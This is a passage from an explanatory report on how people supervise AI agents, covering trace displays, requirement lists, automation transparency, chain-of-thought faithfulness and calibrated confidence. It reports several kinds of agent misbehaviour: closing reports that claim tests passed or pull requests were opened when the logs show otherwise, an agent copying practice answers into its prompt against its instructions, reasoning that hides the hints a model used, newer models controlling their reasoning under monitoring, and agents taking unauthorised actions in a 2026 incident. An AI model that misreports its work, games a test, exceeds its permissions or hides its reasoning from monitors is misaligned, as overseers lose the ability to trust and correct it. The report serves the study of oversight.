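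In some runs, one aircraft reported its position 7.5 nautical miles behind where the radar showed it, and three of the four proposals were wrong as a result. In complex traffic, the participants with the highlighting worked out what was wrong significantly more often. But both groups accepted many of the wrong proposals, and the group with the highlighting did not reject significantly more of them.

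How people used the controls explains part of this. They could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received a proposal, so many of them answered quickly to gain control and then did what they thought best. The "accept" button was above the "reject" button, which may have made it more convenient. The results therefore overstate how much people followed bad advice. The experiment also suggests that a display that shows more options may encourage people to take over from the automation even when the automation is right.

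Speed adds to the difficulty. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes stock traders who moved from making trades to monitoring them. They couldn't follow the trades in real time, so they watched at a higher level of abstraction. Working out what was happening at that level took effort, and they missed more trades in the meantime. A screen that calculated the balances for them would remove some of that effort, which favours the ecological approach, though nobody tested one with these traders.

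People who supervise AI agents also face demands that no display of the work can meet. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that a person who approves an agent's actions has to keep in mind things such as its goals, plan, current state and past actions, and argues that current interfaces don't support this. The shop's screen would hold some of what the operator has to remember, such as which claims the agent had paid. But people may not notice when their attention slips. In a preliminary study of 12 users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

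Noticing a problem also doesn't help someone who isn't allowed to act. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only when it comes with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. An employee who sees the $150 gap but needs a manager's permission to pause the agent may be unable to stop the gap from growing.

Once the alarm had sounded, the turbine operators at Halden had to bring a complicated plant back under control, and their ecological displays gave them no clear benefit. The shop's refund operator can instead stop new payments, which delays some refunds but is a sensible response to almost any unexplained gap. When an agent's work can be stopped safely and with little disruption, the operator can act before understanding the fault.

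### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested an ecological display on people supervising a language-model agent. Simões-Marques, and Simkute and colleagues, recommend the approach for AI based on research in other fields. The nearest controlled study, *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), tested a better view of the agent. Its visual interface for following and steering several agents reduced the time people took to identify key elements in agents' traces by 38% (p = 0.023). But finding something in a trace faster wouldn't reveal a second payment recorded there as a success.

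This gap is part of a wider one in research on human oversight of AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that this research consists largely of conceptual arguments and laboratory studies that use artificial checking tasks.

*Callability Is Not Operability* holds the task, the state of the underlying systems, the injected failure and the model fixed, and changes only the interface through which the agent uses its tools. Researchers could borrow this design to test operators by replaying the same refund runs to everyone and changing only the screen. One group would see the traces and another the balances. The traces group would also need the payment ledger, as a plain list, because otherwise the experiment would test the value of having a ledger rather than the value of displaying the constraint.

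The runs should include faults that break a balance, faults that don't, such as a misdirected message, and days when the only unexpected event is a new postage rule. Counting the money lost and the unnecessary pauses would show whether the balances help people stop the right runs or just lead them to stop runs more often.

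## Checking an agent's work: traces, summaries, requirements and assumptions

The shop's operator can compare refunds with a ledger, but much of the work people give to agents has no such record to check against. For example, someone who asks an agent how much their family would save with annual passes to an aquarium has to judge the answer by looking at how the agent arrived at it. They were often doing something else while the agent worked, so they come back to a finished run and a long trace.

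### Four ways to present a run

Developers use an agent's trace for debugging, and users can check the agent's work from the same trace. A designer can show users the whole trace or a shorter account based on it.

Microsoft researchers asked an agent how much two adults with children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they visited four times in a year. Suppose, with invented prices, that the agent finds a $40 adult ticket and a $300 family pass, and sees that the two-year-old gets in free. It can't find the price for the five-year-old, so it guesses $30. Four visits would then cost $440, and the agent answers that the family would save $140.

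| Presentation | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Every page, click, message and calculation, with screenshots |
| Summary of steps | Open the aquarium's website, find the ticket prices, find the pass price, work out the difference |
| Answer with cited evidence | "You would save $140", with links from the prices to screenshots of the pages they came from |
| Requirements and assumptions | Requirements: four visits, two adults, two children, all met. Assumptions: the five-year-old's ticket costs $30; the family does not live in Washington State |

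The agent's guess is easy to see only in the list of requirements and assumptions. The trace also contains it, but a reader has to find it among the screenshots. The summary can omit it and still contain nothing false, and a reader of the cited answer will spot it only by noticing that one price has no link.

### What people miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies that Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran at Microsoft Research. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser. Users can edit its plan before it starts and take over the browser at any time, and they must approve irreversible actions.

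In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace, which shows the plan, a description of each action, short summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people check work while multitasking.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log counted an item that was not in the cart |
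| Save all of a recipe site's tuna appetisers to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out the saving on aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed the child's price |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

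In six runs, the agent guessed the child's price at the aquarium. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

These counts describe the person and the agent together. A wrong result means that nobody corrected the error, but the person may have noticed it and failed to fix it. The study also tested only one interface, so it can't show that the trace caused the misses. If anything, the scoring was lenient, because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

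Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some didn't follow up on their doubts. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but trusted the answer anyway.

Watching the agent live would catch some of these errors, but people don't expect to do it. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues at Apple (2026) asked 20 employees of a large technology company to use an agent on a mock website for shopping or holiday rentals. A researcher in another room secretly played the agent. Each participant gave it six tasks. It completed one correctly, got stuck in a loop on another and chose the wrong option on a third. The other three involved an ambiguous request, a purchase and contact with another person.

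The participants wanted to see the agent's actions on the screen. But they generally agreed that they wouldn't follow every action in real use, because then the agent would save them little time or energy. Several expected to miss errors when they weren't watching, and one pointed out that a stop button doesn't help if nobody is looking. The study is better evidence of what people want than of what works, because Cheng and colleagues collected opinions and reactions and did not measure how many errors people caught.

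### What an agent's own summary leaves out

Many people read the agent's closing message instead of the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much such messages contain. They used recorded sessions of real developers working with coding agents, and compared each closing report with the log of what the agent had done. Their main measure is omission:

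omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in 11 on average. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A second measure partly allows for this because it is based on what a reader could infer from the report. A language model read only the report and tried to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. Its F1 score against the real log averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

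An unusually thin report is a weak warning that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened.

Some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. One said all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Another said the agent had opened a pull request (a request to merge new code), but according to the log, it had only looked at existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They drew the 99 from claims that their simple matching rules couldn't settle, so this isn't an error rate for reports in general.

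### Flowcharts, citations and lists

For their second study, the Microsoft researchers prepared three short views of finished runs by hand. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A citation view gave the answer in a few sentences, with links to annotated screenshots. The third view listed requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and also listed the assumptions it had made. All three came with the full trace.

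Twelve people took part, eight of whom had been in the first study. They judged each answer correct or incorrect, or replied that they didn't have enough information. For some tasks, the researchers counted that reply as right.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 390 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

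The top row amounts to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23. The ranking is uncertain because each view had its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The flowchart may have come last because its two errors were harder to spot. People also spent the longest on the list, and the extra time alone could explain some of the extra catches.

People liked the list best on average and the flowchart least of the three, though opinions varied widely. Some found the list confusing because it separated the facts from the account of the run. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. When eight of the participants ranked the views by how well they would support checking, they put the full trace first because of its detail, although people using it in the first study had got 10 of 12 aquarium answers wrong.

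### Why a reasonable process misleads

Six of the 12 participants explained at least one wrong judgement by saying that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A list of steps shows what the agent set out to do, but many errors lie in how it carried out a step, and those errors don't change the list. "Find the ticket prices" appears in the summary of the aquarium run whether the agent found the child's price or made it up. Readers compare the steps with what they would have done, find that they match, and approve without checking how the agent carried them out. The refund agent's retries look sensible for the same reason.

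Small chances of error also add up across steps, which is hard to notice while reading because each step looks sound on its own. If an agent has a 97% chance of carrying out each of ten steps correctly, and the errors are independent, it has only a 74% chance of getting the whole run right.

Seeing the agent's process does help people notice missing steps. One participant rejected an answer because the task asked for reviews by parents, and the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. Others couldn't interpret a result without knowing how the agent had reached it. Operators can therefore reasonably use a summary of steps to check whether the agent understood the task, but it is a poor way to check whether the agent did the task properly.

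Evidence can mislead in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because it came with supporting screenshots, and several didn't open all of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which chatbot users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much the same when they treated a plan as a record of the work.

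These shortcuts save real effort. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a study in which verification took up 22.4% of the session. It also cites evidence that as people see more code changes proposed by agents, they approve a larger share of them and comment on fewer lines. This could be due to carelessness or well-founded trust, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

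### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

Of the three Microsoft studies, only the third had a controlled comparison. The researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the requirement's status was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot in the trace.

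Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from runs that used GPT-5, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and which tasks were paired with which interface, asked participants to spend about five minutes on each task, and let them use a web browser freely.

The counts in this table follow from the percentages and averages that the researchers report:

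| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

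Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so a cautious person could have used their doubts to decide which answers to check again. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases.

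With only 12 participants, the study's estimates are imprecise. The researchers report each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. For the time saved in catching errors, g was −0.65, but the interval also included zero. For confidence in missed errors, g was 0.85, and the interval of 0.01 to 1.88 only just excluded zero. That last comparison uses 11 missed errors from each interface and treats them as independent, although the same people contributed errors to both groups.

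The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's trace, even where it was wrong. If the agent claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, the interface showed a tick, which made the claim more convincing without checking it. In the failed pizza order, "three items in the cart" would have had a tick beside it while the cart held two. The cart was the independent record, as the payment ledger is for the shop, and a designer who wants reliable ticks would have to base them on such records wherever they exist.

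Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium example, checking that $440 minus $300 is $140 would not reveal a bad guess at the child's price.

The setting may have hidden a benefit of the new interface. With a browser available, many participants did the task themselves, which would have brought the results for the two interfaces closer together. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

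Even with the new interface, a judgement took 221 seconds on average, which is far too long to spend on each of the shop's daily claims. This kind of checking suits individual answers that are important, or a sample of routine ones.

### What the agent did not find

A person can confirm every line of a trace and still not know what is missing from it. Suppose a recipe site has six tuna appetisers and the agent lists five. All five are genuine and their links work, so a person would discover the sixth only by looking through the site.

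In the third study, all 12 participants thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete. Others wondered whether there were better sources the agent hadn't opened.

Participants in the second study had likewise asked which other options the agent had considered, which sources it had used, and what it had looked for and not found. One preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find, whereas the flowchart and the citations gave an impression of confidence. This is why the new interface had separate marks for "unknown" and "contradicted". The family can telephone the aquarium if the agent couldn't find the child's price, but should reject the answer if the aquarium's website gives a different price from the agent's.

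Cheng and colleagues heard similar requests. One participant didn't need to be told that the agent was clicking the only button on the page, but wanted to see its reasoning wherever it had to make a choice. Another wanted to know about the path the agent hadn't taken, so they could tell it how far to back up. A third suggested drawing the options as a tree, so that a user could send the agent down a different branch. Participants also wanted more detail on unfamiliar websites, even when little was at stake, and wanted to be told when the agent changed an agreed plan.

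All of these requests concern decisions, and a run usually has far fewer decisions than actions. The decisions would be easy to show if there were a way to pick them out of the trace.

### Picking out the decisions automatically

The Microsoft researchers chose the requirements, assumptions and highlights themselves. A real product would need software to choose them, and that software would make its own mistakes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight recent language models can find the decisions a user should check in software projects.

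They built three tests:

- To test for unstated assumptions, they deleted conditions from a project's written requirements and asked the model which behaviours of the program the remaining text didn't cover.
- To test for broken requirements, they changed five behaviours in a program so that it departed from its documentation but still passed its existing tests. For example, a scoring program might accept answers that are similar to the right one instead of identical.
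- To test on real work, they took 100 recorded sessions in which a developer had objected to something the agent did, and gave the model only what came before the objection.

The recorded sessions are the closest to an operator's situation. On these sessions, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, which covered identifying the decision and finding the evidence for it. Sun and colleagues also tried grouping each request with the agent's actions and response before showing the material to the model. This improved most of the scores, but even then none exceeded 0.61.

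Stronger models have appeared since and may do better. But at this level, an automatic list of assumptions would often omit the one the user would have objected to, and people might take a short list to mean there was little to worry about. A few of the Microsoft participants were wary of this, and two suspected that the interface was leaving something out when it showed few assumptions or none.

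### Criteria that change along the way

Some of the trouble comes from the request rather than the agent. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed this, one would have used the average price, another the highest and another the weekend price. The request didn't say which to use, so the agent had to choose, and checking its work would not show that it had chosen correctly.

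People also discovered what they wanted by seeing what was available. In the first study, several added dishes to their order after the agent had opened the menu. Others changed the format of the file they had asked for, and one ended up comparing several restaurants after the first restaurant's website failed. Another participant lowered their standards, noticing that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and deciding that this was probably good enough.

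A list of requirements written before the run can't cover such changes. Participants in the third study asked to be able to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent redo the work to match. Users could then confirm or correct an assumption such as "the family does not live in Washington State". They will still need to do this with better models, because even a model that makes no mistakes has no information about where the family lives unless someone provides it.

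Better models do affect the other findings. The second study used GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5. Newer models outperform both and probably make fewer of the errors that participants faced. People may not catch a larger share of the remaining errors, since rarer errors give them less reason to look.

### Finding a fact and finding a fault

AgentGUI, the visual interface built by Zhao and colleagues, makes a trace quicker to search. They tested it with eight people, using recorded runs in which an agent trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions. Each person answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI, and as many about another run in the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for that agent. The questions covered the agent's activity, use of time, output files, commands and errors.

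With AgentGUI, the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, although part of that rise is due to a score of 50% with the standard viewer. People also found the work less demanding and less frustrating.

Because there were only eight participants, the researchers used an exact test. They took each person's difference in time between the two viewers and calculated the average for all 256 ways of giving the eight differences a plus or minus sign. About six of the 256 averages were at least as large as the real one, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But eight similar people provide limited evidence of how others would do.

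Participants knew from the quiz questions what to look for and where, but an operator who suspects nothing has no such questions to start from. In one of the recorded runs, the agent had copied the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions, and so scored 100% on the practice questions but only 42% on the real test. The times and accuracy scores don't show whether participants would have noticed this serious fault without a question pointing them to it, as an operator would have to.

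### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

The websites in all the Microsoft studies weren't deceptive. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined supervision on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data or an extra item that appears in the shopping cart.

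The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people, who didn't know what the study was about, did eight tasks by themselves. For the other eight, they supervised recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a browser. The screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue as a sign of approval, or skip the task if they disagreed.

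People avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often when supervising than when working alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, which seems to include the ties.) The largest gain was on pre-ticked boxes, which 33% avoided when working alone and 80% when supervising. On websites that made registration look compulsory, the share who avoided the pattern fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one person's result changes these figures by about nine percentage points.

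The study shows that people did better with Operator than alone, but not that their supervision added much. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Almost all the failures under supervision involved those five.

People also noticed less manipulation when they supervised an agent. They said they had seen nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They avoided some traps without recognising them, because they abandoned the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

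Tang and colleagues call one cause attentional tunnelling, meaning that participants looked at the product the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. One approved a purchase of bin bags and realised only on returning to the website that the bags might be too small. Eight people also described switching back and forth between the plan and the actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

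Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product, but nothing on the screen confirmed this. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the web page which parts the agent read, which options it considered and which warning signs it noticed. A supervisor could then see that the agent had approved the terms and conditions without opening them.

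## The agent's own account: plans, reasons and stated confidence

More than half of the people who supervised Operator on manipulative websites had to guess why it had made a choice. An obvious remedy is for the agent to explain its choices. Researchers who study how people work with machines use the term "automation transparency" for how fully an automated system shows its actions, reasons and expectations to the person supervising it.

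*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what can go wrong when automation doesn't show operators what it is doing. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position on the wing, and was more likely to climb too steeply after take-off. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor reported too steep a climb. The cockpit gave pilots no sign that MCAS was active, and the flight manual didn't mention it. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots ended up fighting a system they couldn't understand.

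Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that operators should see all automation. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid silently and saves thousands of lives a year. Boeing assumed MCAS was equally safe to hide, but pilots had to step in when it failed.

### Three levels of transparency

The best-known guide to what an agent should show comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, where Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model with three levels. The levels roughly match the three parts of situation awareness. Here they are for the refund agent just after a timeout:

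| Level | What the agent shows | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current actions and plans | Sending the $50 refund again |
| 2 | Its reasoning | The first request timed out, so the payment failed |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain it is | The customer will have $50; almost certain |

The mistake is at level 2. An operator who knew that a payment can go through despite a timeout could spot it, if the agent waited long enough before retrying. To anyone else, the three statements would seem consistent.

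Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that in the laboratory's own experiments, people consistently performed better as agents became more transparent. But Skraaning and colleagues examined the same line of research and found that performance sometimes rose with each level of transparency and sometimes didn't, and that any effects on situation awareness were weak. Designers had also interpreted the model differently, even within the Army laboratory, so two "level 2" displays might not show the same kind of information.

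### When transparency helped

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments in safety-critical fields that compared more and less transparent automation. They found 1,575 papers and kept 17, nine of them military. The results depended on what people had to do:

| Person's task | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
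|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the automation's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions with no extra workload, but mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise, and take over when necessary | 5 | Mostly better performance and no extra workload, with some exceptions |
| Only watch | 6 | No clear pattern |

Workload rose in only two of the studies. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other, they had more text to read.

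Twelve of the studies used people without relevant expertise, typically students, and some had as few as ten participants. The choice of measure also affected the results. One study found better situation awareness when it tested what people knew, but not when it asked them to rate their own awareness.

A group at the University of Western Australia has since studied proposals in more detail, in experiments where people send uninhabited vehicles on missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) found in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that greater transparency made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload.

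But accuracy can improve without people getting better at catching errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people correctly accepted good advice more often with high transparency than with medium transparency, but they did not reject bad advice more often. This matters to an operator whose main job is to stop an agent when it is wrong. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports that more transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with the automation. Tatasciore and colleagues also found that letting people choose how much to see did not improve accuracy over a fixed setting.

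*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that people checked the automation less and decided sooner when it was more transparent. The paper counts this as a benefit, but it is one only if the account people relied on was right.

Time pressure reduces what people gain from transparency. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Transparency improved accuracy overall, but it didn't make up for the harm from the shorter limit. The refund agent's operator could have even less than 12 seconds, since a retry can follow a timeout almost immediately.

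### When the automation ran the plant

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The first two studied automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as a controller or a protective shutdown. The more transparent versions showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled and gave more detail through additional displays and spoken messages. Operators responded faster, noticed more process deviations and found the work less complex. Their self-rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages gave the reason for a failure as well as what had failed.

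In the third experiment, the automation carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant, and the operators watched and intervened if it was interrupted. Without transparency, they had to work out what was going on from the plant's readings. With transparency, they also had separate displays showing the automation's current step, any alerts, and what it had done and was doing. The extra displays didn't improve the operators' situation awareness, workload or success in reaching the plant's goals, and operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and verified information less often.

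Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't keep up with both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. Both the kind of automation and the placement of the displays differed from the earlier experiments, so this experiment can't show which one caused the result. It is still a reason to be cautious about putting a language-model agent's plan and reasoning in a separate panel, because that arrangement looks more like the third experiment than the first two.

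### Mixed results from the reviews

Reviewers disagree about how far the benefits extend. Tatasciore and Loft cite several reviews in support of transparency, including one by Sargent, Walter and Wickens that covers 81 studies. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 eligible experiments and concluded that there was "little evidence" for transparency as a general principle. One of Rajabiyazdi's analyses pooled ten comparable studies, but they were too few or too inconsistent to establish whether transparency improves task performance on average.

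Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. A decision aid explained its advice with a set of rules, a graph of the readings that had most influenced the advice, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that the explanations improved the students' performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the aid. Rajabiyazdi cites an earlier study in which people given more information performed worse but reported understanding the system better. An operator's feeling that they understand an agent is therefore poor evidence that its explanation helped.

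Some of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. Transparency has helped most when people judge one proposal at a time, much as an operator does when an agent asks to make a large payment. There is weaker evidence that it helps a person who watches an agent work for hours.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In these experiments, researchers designed displays that generally matched how the automation worked. If a planner chose vehicles by travel time and fuel, its display could show both. By contrast, a language model generates text to explain its reasons, and that text is not guaranteed to describe how it reached its decision.

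An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the decision. Suppose the refund agent refuses a claim for a scratched kettle because "the scratch suggests misuse". The shop reruns the claim with one added sentence, in which the customer mentions writing product reviews, and the agent accepts it because "the scratch probably happened in transit". Both reasons are plausible, but if repeated tests give the same result, neither is faithful, because the sentence about reviews changed the decision and the agent never mentioned it. An operator could not detect this from either run alone.

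An agent can report its reason faithfully and still be mistaken. The refund agent may well have retried because it mistook the timeout for a failure, as it stated. Its account would then be honest, but 20 customers would still be paid twice. Faithfulness matters a great deal to the developer, who needs the true cause of the agent's behaviour to change it. The operator also needs to know whether the agent's beliefs about the payments are true, and only the payment records can show that.

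### How often stated reasons are faithful

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers added hints to questions and identified the cases in which the model used the hint. In those cases, the share of chains of thought that revealed the hint was often below 20%, and in some settings only about 1%.

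Later results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Young's evaluation of 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. The paper also cites evidence that training a model only to get the right answer lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Such percentages are hard to compare between studies because, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports, the score changes with the classifier that researchers use to judge the text.

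A hint test also detects only one kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three, each of which needs its own test:

| What may be wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes reasons that sound right | Add something that changes the answer, and see whether the reasons mention it |
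| The model needs the extra computing steps, but the words don't describe them | Change or delete some of the reasoning, and see whether performance falls as expected |
| The choice of words carries hidden content | Reword the reasoning with the same meaning, and see whether performance falls |

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. None of the three had published a set of tests covering all these problems, and they measured faithfulness in different ways, if at all.

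Their disclosures nevertheless suggest that the reasoning of the newest models is becoming harder to rely on:

- OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and it is better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning contains.
- Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but still legible and informative. Its control over its reasoning was no greater than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, once the company allowed for length.
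- Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model.

Earlier models struggled to reshape their reasoning when someone was monitoring it, which was one reason to trust the text. That reason doesn't apply to a model that can control its reasoning, though such a model won't necessarily use this ability to mislead.

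### Incomplete reasons can still be useful

An account that omits something can still help to predict what an agent will do. Davies and Bearman cite an evaluation of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, which found that the models' explanations helped predict their behaviour. Its title describes this as "a positive case for faithfulness". They also cite Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade monitoring when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. A recent model could probably settle a refund claim without written reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning would protect the shop less reliably than it would protect against a harder task, such as a complicated software attack.

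Written reasoning can also reveal an agent's intention before any harm occurs. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity, but the system wasn't running at the time.

In that case, the intended reader was an automated monitor, which can read far more than an operator. Davies and Bearman want developers to report how well such monitors perform with only the agent's actions, with only its reasoning, and with everything. All three companies already publish some such comparisons. If a monitor does no better with the reasoning than without it, there is little point in preserving access to it for monitoring. Researchers could run the same comparison with human operators, for whom every extra line also adds reading time.

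### Who gets to read the reasoning

An operator may never see the agent's original reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead. A summary can introduce errors of its own, such as leaving out the one doubtful step in an otherwise faithful chain of thought.

Developers have reason to keep the original chain of thought private, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend access only for qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. They do not list operators, such as a shop that runs a refund agent.

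Some outsiders already have access to raw chains of thought. The evaluation organisation METR received them from the participating developers, under agreed terms, in a pilot assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind has said it may share them when an evaluation needs them. Anthropic has said it would generally try to give evaluators information about a model's architecture if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that is different from giving access to chains of thought.

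Even the original reasoning can be hard to read. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report on a misbehaving agent. The report printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from the reasoning of the agent's sub-agents, presumably because readers couldn't have followed the extracts otherwise. Davies and Bearman propose that developers score legibility from 0, for unintelligible text, to 4, for text that is easy to follow. An operator with seconds to decide would need a short text that scores close to 4.

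### How sure the agent is

The third level of the Army model includes uncertainty, which an agent can express as a percentage. The percentages are calibrated if they match how often the agent is right. For example, about 75% of the decisions it marks as 75% certain should be correct.

Suppose the refund agent attaches a percentage to each of its 400 daily decisions about whether a return is valid, and a careful reviewer later finds the mistakes:

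| Stated confidence | Decisions | Mistakes if calibrated | Mistakes if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 3 | 30 |
| 75% | 100 | 25 | 25 |

If the agent is calibrated, an operator who reviews only the 100 less certain decisions can find 25 of the day's 28 mistakes. A random sample of 100 decisions would contain seven mistakes on average. If the agent is overconfident, an operator who does the same review can find 25 of 55 mistakes but will miss the 30 among the decisions the agent was more certain about.

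An agent's stated confidence has to be calibrated and also separate sound decisions from doubtful ones. An agent that marked each of 400 decisions as 93% certain would be perfectly calibrated if 28 were wrong, but the operator wouldn't know which ones to review.

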